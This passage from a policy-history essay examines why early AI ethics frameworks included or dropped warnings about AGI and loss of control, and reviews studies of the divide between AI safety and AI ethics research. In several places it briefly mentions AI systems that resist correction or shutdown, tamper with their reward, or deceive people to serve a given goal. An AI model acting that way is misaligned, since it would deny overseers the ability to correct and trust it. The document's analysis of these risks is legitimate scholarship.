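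The organisers of the IEEE's initiative were also wary of alarm, and had set out to get past "paranoia" about AI. When version 1 of *Ethically Aligned Design* came out that December, Konstantinos Karachalios, who ran the IEEE's standards association, said that practical recommendations from technologists would help people move beyond their fears and benefit from the technology. This approach made sense for an engineers' association, because its members were unlikely to read guidelines that treated their work as a threat.

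The aim did not keep superintelligence out of the first two versions, but it may have affected their tone. The chairs of the committee on AGI came from two organisations that openly discussed human extinction, yet their 2016 chapter never mentioned it.

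## Documents that did discuss advanced AI, and the reasons they gave

In January 2017, a month after the IEEE published its first chapter on AGI, AI researchers at a conference in California endorsed a list of principles that mentions existential risk by name. The European Parliament, OpenAI and a state-backed institute in Beijing also addressed advanced AI over the next two and a half years. Officials in Washington, a panel at Stanford and a committee of the House of Lords considered the subject too, but explained why it should have little influence on their advice.

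### The Asilomar Principles

The Future of Life Institute organised the California conference to find out whether AI researchers had a shared vision for the technology. The institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes the procedure. The organisers collected views from existing reports, condensed them into a list and surveyed the attendees about it before the conference. There, small groups discussed the revised list, added several principles and sometimes produced competing versions of the same one. The organisers then asked everyone about every version. At least 90 percent of the participants supported each of the 23 principles on the final list.

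Most of the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) would fit into any first-wave framework, since they cover privacy, responsibility, shared benefits and explanations for court decisions. The exceptions are the last five, under the heading "Longer-term Issues". These call for planning against catastrophic and existential risks "commensurate with their expected impact", and for "strict safety and control measures" on systems that could rapidly improve or copy themselves. Earlier principles ask designers to make sure that the goals of highly autonomous systems match human values, and ask developers to cooperate so that nobody cuts corners on safety.

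Ninety percent is a demanding threshold, but the institute chose whom to invite. CSER (2017) reported that all three of its co-founders spoke or sat on panels, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford also sent people. According to Gizmodo Australia, the attendees came from many fields, including engineering, physics, economics, philosophy and law, but someone who found the subject absurd would have had little reason to attend.

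Some sceptics did attend, including Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington. He said he could sign because he agreed with the principle of "capability caution". As a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions of any kind, including about AI's limits. But the principle bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI might arrive very soon, which would distract people from nearer and potentially devastating problems. He worried more about lost jobs, and about a terrorist programming an AI system to kill, than about a system that decided to kill on its own. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that people working on AI safety should plan for the worst case, as cryptographers do, and assume that AI will become as capable as possible, because they will lose nothing if they are wrong.

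Yampolskiy considered only the benefit of being prepared, while Weld considered the attention that preparation would take from other problems. Both could sign the same text because its disputed parts were worded conditionally. A signatory who thought the expected impact of existential risk was close to zero was committing to do almost nothing about it.

Asilomar's voting rule also helped. Two members of the AI HLEG, 4 percent of the group, reportedly threatened to leave over its passage on long-term risks. Under Asilomar's rule, two objectors in a group of that size could not have kept a principle off the list.

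Francesca Rossi, who later sat on the AI HLEG, also signed. She called value alignment the principle "closest to my heart", but said it should also cover systems that only advise a person, who then makes the final decision. This extension is sensible, but it makes value alignment sound like good teamwork between people and machines, while most of the worry about control concerns systems that act without a person making the final decision.

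### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI had set out to build AGI, so it did not have to persuade anyone who thought the idea was far-fetched. Its staff refined the OpenAI Charter over two years, with comments from people inside and outside the company. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so the definition includes acting with little supervision.

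OpenAI said it discussed safety because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a competitive race with no time for adequate precautions. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would typically do so when the other project had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years. OpenAI also expected to publish less of its research in future, for safety and security reasons.

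Few first-wave texts commit their issuer to giving up so much. But the promise was hard to enforce, because OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was safety-conscious, and it left the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI also used the charter to justify its own business, writing that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence, since advocacy alone would not be enough. Unlike a seller of credit-scoring software, a company in that position gains something from talking about AGI, because the warning implies that its product will be extremely powerful.

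Clark (2018) included the charter's full text in his written testimony when he spoke for OpenAI at a US House of Representatives hearing on 18 April, days after the charter was published.

OpenAI issued a new set of principles in April 2026 that omits its promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) saw less emphasis on AGI, which is true of the headings (democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability) but less true of the text beneath them. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still gives AGI as the company's mission, warns that AI models might help someone create a new pathogen, and expects periods when OpenAI must work with governments and rival developers to solve serious alignment problems "before proceeding further". He also writes that the company's nervousness about releasing GPT-2 in 2019 was misplaced. The new wording commits OpenAI to less because it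 no longer includes a condition that would trigger the commitment or specifies what the company would give up.

### One clause in Beijing

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released its principles on 25 May 2019. According to Packt Hub, the academy is backed by China's science ministry and the Beijing city government, and worked with Peking University, Tsinghua University and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, led the drafting.

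The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles* end with a principle on long-term planning, which encourages continuous research on the potential risks of AGI and superintelligence. The document also calls for "strategic designs" to keep AI beneficial in the future, without explaining what those would be. The other 14 principles deal with familiar subjects such as bias, consent, education and jobs, although one asks developers to keep improving the "controllability" of their systems and another warns against a "malicious AI race".

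Zeng's public reasons were about cooperation more than danger. In Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019), he called the development of AI "a common challenge for all humanity" and said the principles showed a willingness to talk to other countries. Long-term risk is a suitable topic for such talks because no country can deal with it alone and discussing it doesn't require anyone to criticise China's existing use of AI. This may help explain why the principles include a clause on long-term risk, but Zeng did not say so.

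Digital Watch's *Chinese institutes and companies launch Beijing AI Principles* lists Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent among the endorsers. Large companies were therefore willing to endorse a text that mentioned superintelligence, at least when it recommended only research.

### How the European Parliament lost its warning

The European Parliament took up advanced AI while working on civil law rules for robotics. Its Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on those rules in 2015, and the group delivered a draft in May 2016, according to the Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts a text and steers it through the committee.

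One recital in the draft stated the control problem about as bluntly as any official text of the period. It said that AI might surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. Unless people prepared for this, it could threaten "humanity's capacity to control its own creation" and perhaps the survival of the species. The European Parliament published the changes that members proposed that autumn:

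- Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg wanted to delete the recital.
- Axel Voss wanted to keep the prediction and delete the warning.
- Angel Dzhambazki wanted to place the danger "at some future point" and make it depend on a lack of close monitoring.
- Notis Marias wanted to say that AI might surpass people only "to some degree".
- Delvaux herself wanted to replace "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective" and keep the warning.

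By January 2017, the recital in Delvaux's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) had shrunk to a single statement, that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". The full Parliament kept that wording in February. It looks like a compromise between Delvaux's vaguer date and Voss's cut. The statement makes little sense on its own, because it keeps the most speculative part of the original and leaves out why it matters.

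The members gave no reasons for these amendments. Schaake and van Miltenburg also proposed replacing a recital about faulty code and hacked robots with one about developers' duty to build in security and accept legal liability, and Parliament adopted the replacement. Parliament also dropped a recital about robots taking people's jobs that was still in the committee's January text. Superintelligence was thus one of several worries that members removed from the opening of the resolution. This fits a general wish to sound welcoming to innovation better than it fits a particular dislike of talk about AGI.

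The practical parts of the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) were stronger on agentic risk. The resolution calls for a guarantee that people have control over intelligent machines "at all times", and for research into possible long-term risks. A code of conduct in the annex asks engineers for "reversibility", meaning that a robot has a model of which of its actions it can undo and how. A template licence for designers also mentions kill switches. Reversibility is the more useful idea for an agent that takes many steps. If the supermarket's ordering system places 300 bad orders overnight, someone needs to be able to cancel them as well as stop the next one.

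The same annex lists the four medical principles that AI4People adopted a year later, as duties for robotics engineers, and includes reversibility alongside them. A framework could therefore use medical principles without leaving out questions about control.

The resolution passed by 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*. It asked the Commission for legislation on questions "foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years", which would have excluded most long-term questions. The Commission could refuse to propose a law if it gave reasons, as EUbusiness explained.

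### Why the White House set superintelligence aside

The White House report of October 2016 contains the fullest official argument for setting advanced AI aside. A subcommittee with members from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and NASA, drafted it after five public workshops and 161 written comments.

In the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), officials describe an intelligence explosion and admit that it could end in human extinction. They then conclude that such concerns "should have little impact on current policy". Their argument has three steps:

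1. AGI is at least decades away, in the view of private-sector experts and of the council's own technology committee. A covering letter calls it "very unlikely" within 20 years.
2. The best preparation for distant risks is to deal with the security, privacy and safety risks of existing systems, and to fund research on longer-term capabilities.
3. The government should do those things even if the distant risks are imaginary, so it doesn't need to decide whether they are real.

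The officials based the first step partly on past failed predictions. They recalled that Herbert Simon, a founder of the field, predicted in 1957 that a computer would outplay people at chess within ten years, but it took 40. They also thought each narrow use of AI needed its own methods, so nobody could turn a program for one task into a general one. That was a fair description of AI in 2016, but general-purpose language models have since undermined it.

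The second step is the weakest. Research on today's systems may carry over to more capable ones, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* assumed. If so, the officials were right that one policy serves both purposes. But some measures, such as OpenAI's promise to stop competing and the "strict" controls on self-improving systems in the Asilomar Principles, make sense only if the distant risk is real. Neither measure would have applied to anything in 2016, and the officials limited their claim to the "near-to-medium term". Their argument was therefore sound for a while, but someone would have to notice when it no longer was.

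One of the subcommittee's jobs was to watch for important milestones in AI. According to MIRI, researchers at the workshops suggested three: a single system that handles a wider range of loosely defined tasks, a single method that replaces several separate ones, and progress on "transfer learning", which means applying what a system learned from one task to another. President Obama similarly told *Wired* that it was prudent to have benchmarks for general intelligence, and he expected that people would see it coming over three decades, or five, and "figure it out". This plan works only if there is enough time between the warning and the danger, and if an institution still has the job of watching when the warning comes. The plan gave people writing ethical principles no reason to mention AGI in the meantime.

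Some of the people who wrote to the White House also urged restraint because they thought alarm itself does harm. A group within the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional society, blamed the media and "celebrity non-experts" for public fear of superhuman AI. It warned that exaggerated beliefs about AI lead people to use it carelessly, and that disappointment then leads to a backlash against research. The Niskanen Center, a think tank in Washington, argued that officials should not use alarming language about a risk nobody could quantify. It added that private groups such as OpenAI were already working on the risk. Andrew Critch of MIRI thought the field's own habits were the problem. He wrote that machine learning researchers tend to build something and see what happens, while computer security experts try to break their own systems first, and that a very capable AI would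 call for the security experts' approach.

MIRI called the report "very promising", even though the officials had played down the risk that MIRI exists to work on. It had good reason to be pleased, because the open letter of 2015 had asked for research and the government was now recommending it. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the report's comparison between AI and mobile computing. He suspected that officials knew the comparison was too modest and had used it to avoid alarming the public. He offered no evidence about their motives, but the officials had heard from people who wanted them to avoid alarm.

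### Stanford, the House of Lords and AI Now

The One Hundred Year Study at Stanford had a panel of 17 members, most of them computer scientists. The panel wrote about "life in 2030" in a typical North American city, a scope that excluded most of the distant future. It found no cause for concern that AI was an *imminent* threat to humankind. Oren Etzioni, one of the computer scientists on the panel, made the broader claim that experts saw no threat in superintelligence. People who worried about AGI could have accepted the panel's narrower claim, since few of them expected a catastrophe by 2030.

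The House of Lords appointed a select committee in 2017 to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of advances in AI. Its report, *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* (April 2018), says that the committee discussed superintelligent machines but believed that the real opportunities and risks of AI were more mundane, though still pressing. Like the White House, the committee had considered the subject and made a judgement about it. The report also proposes five principles for a national AI code, the last of which is that nobody should give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. This covers a deliberate decision to give a machine such power, but not a machine that deceives people because deception serves the goal they gave it.

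The AI Now Institute in New York started from present harms. It grew out of a July 2016 symposium on the near-term social and economic effects of AI. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker led the symposium, and the White House co-hosted it. Their first report covered health care, labour, inequality and ethics. A few weeks before the symposium, Crawford had argued in the *New York Times* that worry about superintelligence was distracting people from the discrimination that existing systems caused. Her argument was close to Weld's objection at Asilomar, but she built a research programme on it.

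AI Now's programme produced demands that officials could act on immediately. In its 2017 report, AI Now asked public agencies in areas such as criminal justice, health care and welfare to stop using "black box" systems, whose workings outsiders cannot examine. Nobody who worried about AGI in 2017 had an equally specific request for a city government. That made AI Now's agenda easier to copy into principles, whatever one thinks of its view that AGI was a distraction.

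### What separates the two groups

| Document | Convener | Members' fields | Mandate | How it was adopted | Treatment of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principles, 2017 | Future of Life Institute | AI, economics, law, philosophy and others | Find the AI community's shared vision | At least 90% support for each principle | Five of 23 principles on longer-term issues |
| OpenAI charter, 2018 | OpenAI | Company staff, with outside comments | Guide the company's work on AGI | Company decision | Main subject |
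| Beijing AI Principles, 2019 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Mainly AI research | Research, use, governance and long-term planning | Institutions endorsed the text | One of 15 principles, plus "controllability" in another |
| European Parliament resolution, 2017 | Legal Affairs Committee | Elected politicians | Civil law on robots | Majority vote | Warning cut; reversibility and kill switches in the annex |
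| White House report, 2016 | National Science and Technology Council | Government officials | Survey AI and advise federal agencies | Subcommittee draft, approved by its parent committee | Considered; "little impact on current policy" |
| Stanford panel report, 2016 | One Hundred Year Study | Mostly computer science | City life in 2030 | Joint report by the panel | No imminent threat |
| House of Lords report, 2018 | House of Lords | Peers from various professions | Economic, ethical and social implications of AI | Agreed by the committee | Considered; other risks judged more real |
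| AI Now reports, from 2016 | AI Now | Social science, law and technology | Social effects in the near term | Authors' decision | Outside the subject |

The members' fields do not explain well why the groups reached different conclusions, since computer scientists were prominent both at Asilomar and on the Stanford panel. Voting rules do not explain the difference well either. The European Parliament needed only a majority, yet the warning disappeared there much as it did under the AI HLEG's consensus rule. This weakens the case for blaming consensus, although consensus may still have made it easier for the AI HLEG to cut the warning.

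The documents' time horizons better predict whether they discussed advanced AI. The Stanford panel looked only as far as 2030, AI Now covered the near term, and the European Parliament looked 10 to 15 years ahead, while the White House asked what should change current policy. OpenAI and the Beijing academy had mandates that included the long term, and the Future of Life Institute set no limit. The Lords are the only unclear case, because their mandate named no period. But conveners choose a horizon partly based on what already interests them, and two of the three texts with the most on advanced AI came from organisations that existed to work on it. The comparison therefore partly reflects that people who cared about AGI wrote about it.

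Beijing is the more informative case, because the academy had broad interests and could easily have left the clause out. It may have differed from the European Parliament because of what happened after the first draft. Delvaux had to submit her recital to colleagues who could amend it line by line, and they proposed five changes. Zeng led the drafting of a text that other institutions endorsed as a whole, though his partners may have asked for changes in private. The IEEE's chapter on AGI similarly lasted as long as its own committee controlled the wording. Asilomar is the exception, because the longer-term principles survived even though participants could change or reject anything. But those participants had come to a conference run by an institute concerned with large-scale risk.

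Eight cases are too few to settle this, and they are unrepresentative. People remember these documents partly for their positions on AGI, while most of the 84 texts that Jobin and colleagues counted took no recorded position on it. A better test would take a random sample of those texts and find out who wrote each first draft and who could cut text from it, but most of the companies on the list never published either fact.

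## Studies of the two research communities

In *Reconciliation between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Baum called the two sides of this argument "presentists" and "futurists" and tried to reconcile them. People now usually call them AI ethics, whose researchers mostly study near-term harm, and AI safety, whose researchers study the control problem and much else. If the drafters of the first-wave frameworks belonged to one community and seldom met or read the other, that might explain much of what they left out. Several teams have measured how separate the two communities are, but mostly using papers from after 2019.

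### How the two fields formed

In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) date AI safety and AI ethics as organised fields to the mid-2010s. AI safety grew out of arguments about existential risk by Bostrom and by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI. AI ethics grew out of older research on technology and society, and gained momentum when AI systems in use began to cause documented harm.

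The paper attached to the 2015 open letter covered the problems that both research communities studied, and the two might have stayed together. A year and a half later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* left privacy and fairness to other researchers. This was a sensible way to keep an engineering paper short, but it also meant that the two groups read different papers.

Two annual AI ethics conferences began in 2018, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference devoted solely to it, and its researchers often publish preprints (papers released before peer review) and blog posts. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual ecosystem outside the universities, which freed them from academia's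 drawbacks but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. One disadvantage was that an official who searched academic databases for the control problem would have found little.

A discourse analysis of the academic debate on AGI gives an idea of how little scholars had written about the ethics of AGI. In about May 2019, a researcher searched two large databases, one for engineering and one for philosophy, for works on the ethics of AGI or superintelligence. The engineering database alone held more than 20 million articles, but the search produced 81 relevant articles and books: 38 from engineering, 39 from philosophy and 4 from both. The researcher then read them closely and sorted the ethical passages by theme.

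Both groups of writers treated existential risk as the central issue. The technical writers wanted technical experts to have more authority in governing AGI, while the philosophers preferred public participation. Everyone in the sample had chosen to write about AGI, so their agreement isn't evidence of what engineers or philosophers in general believed. But the sample's even split between the two groups doesn't support Hagendorff's suggestion that philosophers would have been more likely than computer scientists to raise AGI in the guidelines.

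In *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the AI safety community outside the journals. They describe it as an "epistemic community", a group that shares values and ways of producing knowledge. They looked at four activities that sustain it: web forums and career advice, forecasting about AI, safety research, and prize competitions. The paper opens with an imagined student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job building language models. The student then realises that the community increasingly shapes how officials and journalists think about AI.

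Much of this community is united by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good, and longtermism, the view that improving the distant future should be a moral priority. A lot of money arrived in 2022 through the Future Fund, a grant-maker linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which went bankrupt that year, but this was too late to affect the first wave of frameworks. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine AI ethics in any depth, so their work can't show whether that field is less close-knit.

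### Who works with whom

The largest attempt to measure the separation is *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, by Roytburg and Miller (2025). They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used a list of 216 keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They counted a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. Only 9.5 percent were mixed. They then linked authors who had written together, keeping the 4,564 with at least two papers, and found that 83.1 percent of collaborations stayed within one field.

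This figure is easy to misread because 51 percent of the authors in the network had mixed records. Roytburg and Miller give separate figures of 73.5 percent for safety authors and 68.2 percent for ethics authors, and the three percentages are consistent only if the overall one excludes every tie to a mixed author. So when two single-field authors wrote together, they came from the same field about five times in six, compared with about half the time if pairing were random. Specialists in the two fields do mostly write separately, but many authors fall between them. It is hard to say how many, because one keyword from the other field's list is enough to classify an author as "mixed".

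Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people. The best-connected 5 percent of authors lie on 88.1 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But when the two researchers randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels across the same network, the figure was 86.4 percent. Most of this concentration comes from the usual handful of prolific authors and would exist even if there were no camps. A better sign of separation is that chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 percent after shuffling, which is a real but not huge gap.

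*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) looks at what the papers discuss, because people can read each other's work without writing papers together. It covers 3,555 papers up to July 2025. Half come from FAccT and AIES, and the rest from an earlier collection of safety papers and from 35 safety labs and researchers. A language model scored how seriously each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the concerns of both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the papers themselves.

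They classified 95.4 percent of the papers as "disengaged". Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60 percent of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Of the 163 papers that engaged, 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's whole approach. Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to attack, but the counts were small, at 26 and 6.

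Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but their scores cannot detect such a refusal. A researcher writing about classifying blurred photographs has no particular reason to mention discrimination or AGI. Specialists in most sciences ignore most neighbouring fields, so it is hard to tell whether 95 percent is unusual without comparing two other neighbouring fields.

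They also found that the two fields study different aspects of AI agents. Ethics researchers usually ask what happens to people who interact with an agent, while safety researchers ask what an agent might do on its own or with other agents. A committee that consulted only ethics researchers could discuss agents at length without considering the control problem.

Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than the others did and placed less value on research with human subjects. Most participants came through a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which tries to bring the two fields together, so the survey probably missed people who avoid the other field altogether. Respondents had worked in the area for 4.4 years on average, so most probably started after the first wave.

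### Two meanings of "AI safety"

These counts depend on how one defines a safety researcher. For *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh searched two academic databases for papers on AI or machine learning that used words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They finished the search in November 2023, added papers by following references from 11 influential works, and kept 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The most common was noise and outliers, for example a classifier that fails on corrupted images. The rarest was undesirable behaviour, which covers agents that resist correction or tamper with their own reward and includes the few papers that discussed existential risk directly.

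They concluded that AI safety is much broader than existential risk and continues an older tradition of engineering safety. That is true of the papers they reviewed, but they left out web forums and most preprints, where people worried about existential risk do much of their writing. Ahmed and colleagues started from those forums and found a community that concern about existential risk had helped to create. The two teams were using "AI safety" to refer to largely different groups of people.

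In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that defining AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI conflicts with how safety researchers and organisations talk about their field. The definition, which they find appealing, would make someone who corrects a biased loan program a safety researcher.

The ambiguity of "AI safety" probably influenced the committees. A drafter who looked up the term in 2018 might have found research on classifiers that cope with bad data, written a principle about reliable systems, and reasonably believed that it covered the subject. Most first-wave texts used "safety" in roughly this sense.

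### From a grant to a seat on a committee

The separation between the fields could affect policy in five steps:

1. Different funders pay for different research. A foundation worried about extinction supports work on control, while a research council worried about discrimination supports work on fairness.
2. The researchers take their results to different conferences, journals and websites.
3. They cite what they have read, so each field ends up with its own famous names and standard works.
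4. An official who needs experts looks for well-known names, or asks an expert the department already trusts. Both methods tend to produce people from the same field.
5. Those experts bring their own standard works to the committee, and the committee's report gives the next official another reason to invite them.

Nobody has tested the whole chain. The first step has the least evidence, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left funding out of their 2026 analysis, though they conceded that it may be one of the main causes of open hostility between the fields. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) treats money and competition as contributing factors but rejects them as the sole explanation. The counts support the second and third steps for the 2020s. The evidence for the fourth is mostly examples. In 2024, for instance, the European Commission chose Yoshua Bengio, by then a leading voice on AI safety, to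 chair a working group on its code of practice for general-purpose AI.

The first wave of frameworks only partly fits this chain. The AI HLEG's members applied through an open call, so the Commission was not limited to people it already knew. Both that group and the White House heard about the control problem and then decided how much to say about it. Isolation better explains the company principles, whose writers may never have come across the subject. It may also explain why Tallinn had so few allies and why they had so little peer-reviewed work to cite.

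The frameworks may also have widened the gap between the two research communities, the same gap that people now use to explain what the frameworks left out. Bo and colleagues write that visible harms led researchers and policymakers to draw up ethical principles, while FAccT and AIES gained prominence. Each new set of principles gave AI ethics researchers something official to study and cite, as Jobin and colleagues did when they counted 84 such documents.

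A map of co-authors cannot show what a committee decided or why. It would link everyone who wrote the AI4People framework, including the three who helped run the IEEE initiative, but it would not show why the IEEE's chapter on AGI went no further.

### Proposals to bring the fields together

Baum thought that presentists and futurists had more in common with each other than with computer scientists who build AI purely for its intellectual interest. He proposed that both sides campaign together for AI that benefits society, through new professional norms, technical research and policy. He added that emphasising near-term AI would often be worthwhile, because researchers and officials were more interested in it.

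In *Bridging Near- and Long-Term Concerns about AI* (January 2019), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both of Cambridge, argued that the division was a mistake because research on present problems can help with later ones and early decisions about AI can shape what comes after. The article came out while the AI HLEG's consultation was open.

Both arguments are sensible, but following them could make the control problem less visible. If measures against near-term harm also help with later risks, an advocate can ask for those measures without mentioning AGI. Avin and Belfield's response to the AI HLEG left out AGI and looks a lot like an example of this. There is no evidence that they were following Baum's advice, but the wish to find common ground is a plausible reason why people who worried about control put so little public pressure on the committees.

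Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels themselves. They argued that "near-term" and "long-term" run together four separate questions: how advanced the AI would have to be, how soon its effects would arrive, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they would be. Three examples, judged as someone might have judged them in 2019, show why this matters:

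| | Supermarket's ordering agent | Agent that runs a power grid | AGI that improves itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| How advanced? | Already possible | Somewhat beyond systems in use | Far beyond any existing system |
| How soon? | Overnight | Perhaps within years | Unknown, perhaps decades |
| How certain? | Fairly well understood | Uncertain | Highly speculative |
| How extreme? | One company loses money | A region loses electricity | Possibly human extinction |

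The AI HLEG grouped all such risks under "longer-term concerns", so members who rejected AGI had little reason to consider risks involving the power grid. Prunkl and Whittlestone's paper uses four questions instead of one. With those questions, members could have dropped AGI and kept the risks involving the power grid, but the paper appeared ten months after the guidelines.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, proposed a way to cooperate without settling the argument. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about fundamental reasons can often still agree on a particular measure. For example, one person might want AI systems tested before release to prevent discrimination, and another to prevent loss of control.

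The AI HLEG agreed on a specific rule, that systems with less human oversight need more testing, without having to agree on the general idea behind it. On long-term risk, it agreed on the general idea but dropped the particulars. If the two communities agree only on specific rules, they will disagree again when there is only enough money to test for one of the dangers.

Later proposals are more practical. Roytburg and Miller want benchmarks that test a model for both fairness and resistance to misuse, and conference tracks that require technical and social scientists to write together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend research on how one field's safeguards affect the other's concerns. Filters that reduce toxic language, for example, can bias a model against marginalised groups. This is a good argument for cooperation because nobody has to change their mind about AGI to accept it.

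### A disagreement about power

All these proposals assume that the two sides could work together if they understood each other better. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harms of AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres reject that assumption in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements share a history that goes back to eugenics, and that they drive both the race to build AGI and much of the alarm about it. In their view, talk of future extinction draws attention away from people whom AI companies are harming now, and helps a small, wealthy group decide what everyone's future should be.

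In *AI Going Rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and reached a related conclusion. They found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Some of the papers they quote make weak arguments, such as one that expects AI to become aware of its own mortality, but Russell and colleagues' argument about off switches does not depend on such awareness. By reviewing only peer-reviewed work, Bareis and colleagues also excluded many of the preprints and books in which supporters make their best case.

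An idea's history does not show whether it is true, so a system could resist shutdown regardless of what critics think of the people who first raised that concern. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that confrontation can lead people to assume bad intentions, and that not everyone in AI safety is a longtermist. The bundle can also group together people who oppose each other's views. Bareis and colleagues name the investor Marc Andreessen among people whose political ties helped bring existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, although he has publicly ridiculed the idea that AI might wipe out humanity.

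Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument, separate from their historical one. They say that engineers need a defined purpose to test a system against, so nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and developers should instead build systems with a clear and limited task. Many people who worry about the control problem would agree that nobody yet knows how to make such a general system safe, and they might even support the same restrictions. The two sides still disagree about who should decide, whose losses count first, and whether anyone should be trying to build AGI at all.

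Better contact between the fields would not settle those questions, and it probably would not have changed the AI HLEG's text. Floridi already knew the argument about superintelligence and rejected it, partly because he thought it distracted people from real evils. That objection depends on the claim that concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other, which researchers can test.

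## Surveys and experiments on competing concerns

The idea that one public problem can draw attention away from another is much older than the argument about AI. In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (1988), the sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk argued that the number of problems a society worries about depends less on how many harms there are than on how much attention its institutions can give. A newspaper has one front page, and a parliamentary committee has limited hours and staff. Hilgartner and Bosk called this limit a "carrying capacity". When one problem gains attention, another usually loses some, unless the institution expands its capacity.

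Drama, novelty and the support of powerful groups help a problem win a place on an agenda. Success also spreads, because journalists, officials and campaigners follow one another's work. Once a problem has a place, people still compete over how to define it. AI could get onto an agenda as a problem of discrimination, jobs or control, and the winning definition would affect which experts an institution consulted.

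### What the theory predicts for a committee

A committee writing ethical principles has a page limit, so it is likely to favour topics that fit into a sentence or two. It also has a deadline, which makes it likely to favour topics such as privacy, for which other bodies have already published wording. Its members often have to agree, and disputes take time, so they are less likely to include topics on which they disagree.

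Suppose a committee has ten hours of meetings left and six topics its members consider equally important. Five would take two hours each to settle. The sixth, the control problem, would take six hours because members disagree about whether it is real. The committee can settle either the five easier topics or control and two others. A sensible chair would choose the five and drop control, even though nobody had become less worried about it.

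The documents partly support the theory that competing concerns crowded out catastrophic risk. Page limits explain little, since even the very short Asilomar Principles mention catastrophic risk. Deadlines and disputes explain more, but the AI HLEG does not fit the theory well. Its members spent more time arguing about AGI than about anything else, yet most of the text on it was still cut. The group also softened its language on face recognition and citizen scoring, so near-term harms did not simply displace AGI.

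Crowding out is more plausible for committees in which nobody raised the control problem. But those committees would have been just as silent if their members had judged the risk too remote, so it helps to know what AI researchers thought of the risk at the time.

### What AI researchers believed in 2016

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed machine learning researchers in May and June 2016, a few months before the first of the main frameworks appeared. They contacted 1,634 authors from two leading conferences, and 352 replied. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined answers gave a 50 percent chance of this within 45 years and a 10 percent chance within nine. The White House's covering letter that October was somewhat more confident than the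 researchers, calling AGI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

Respondents who had been undergraduates in China gave a median of 28 years, and those who had been undergraduates in the United States gave 76. This difference may be one reason the Beijing principles had a clause on AGI and most Western texts did not, although many of the Asian respondents were working elsewhere by then.

Grace and colleagues also asked how such machines would affect humanity in the long run. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". The median chances of a good and an extremely good outcome were 25 and 20 percent.

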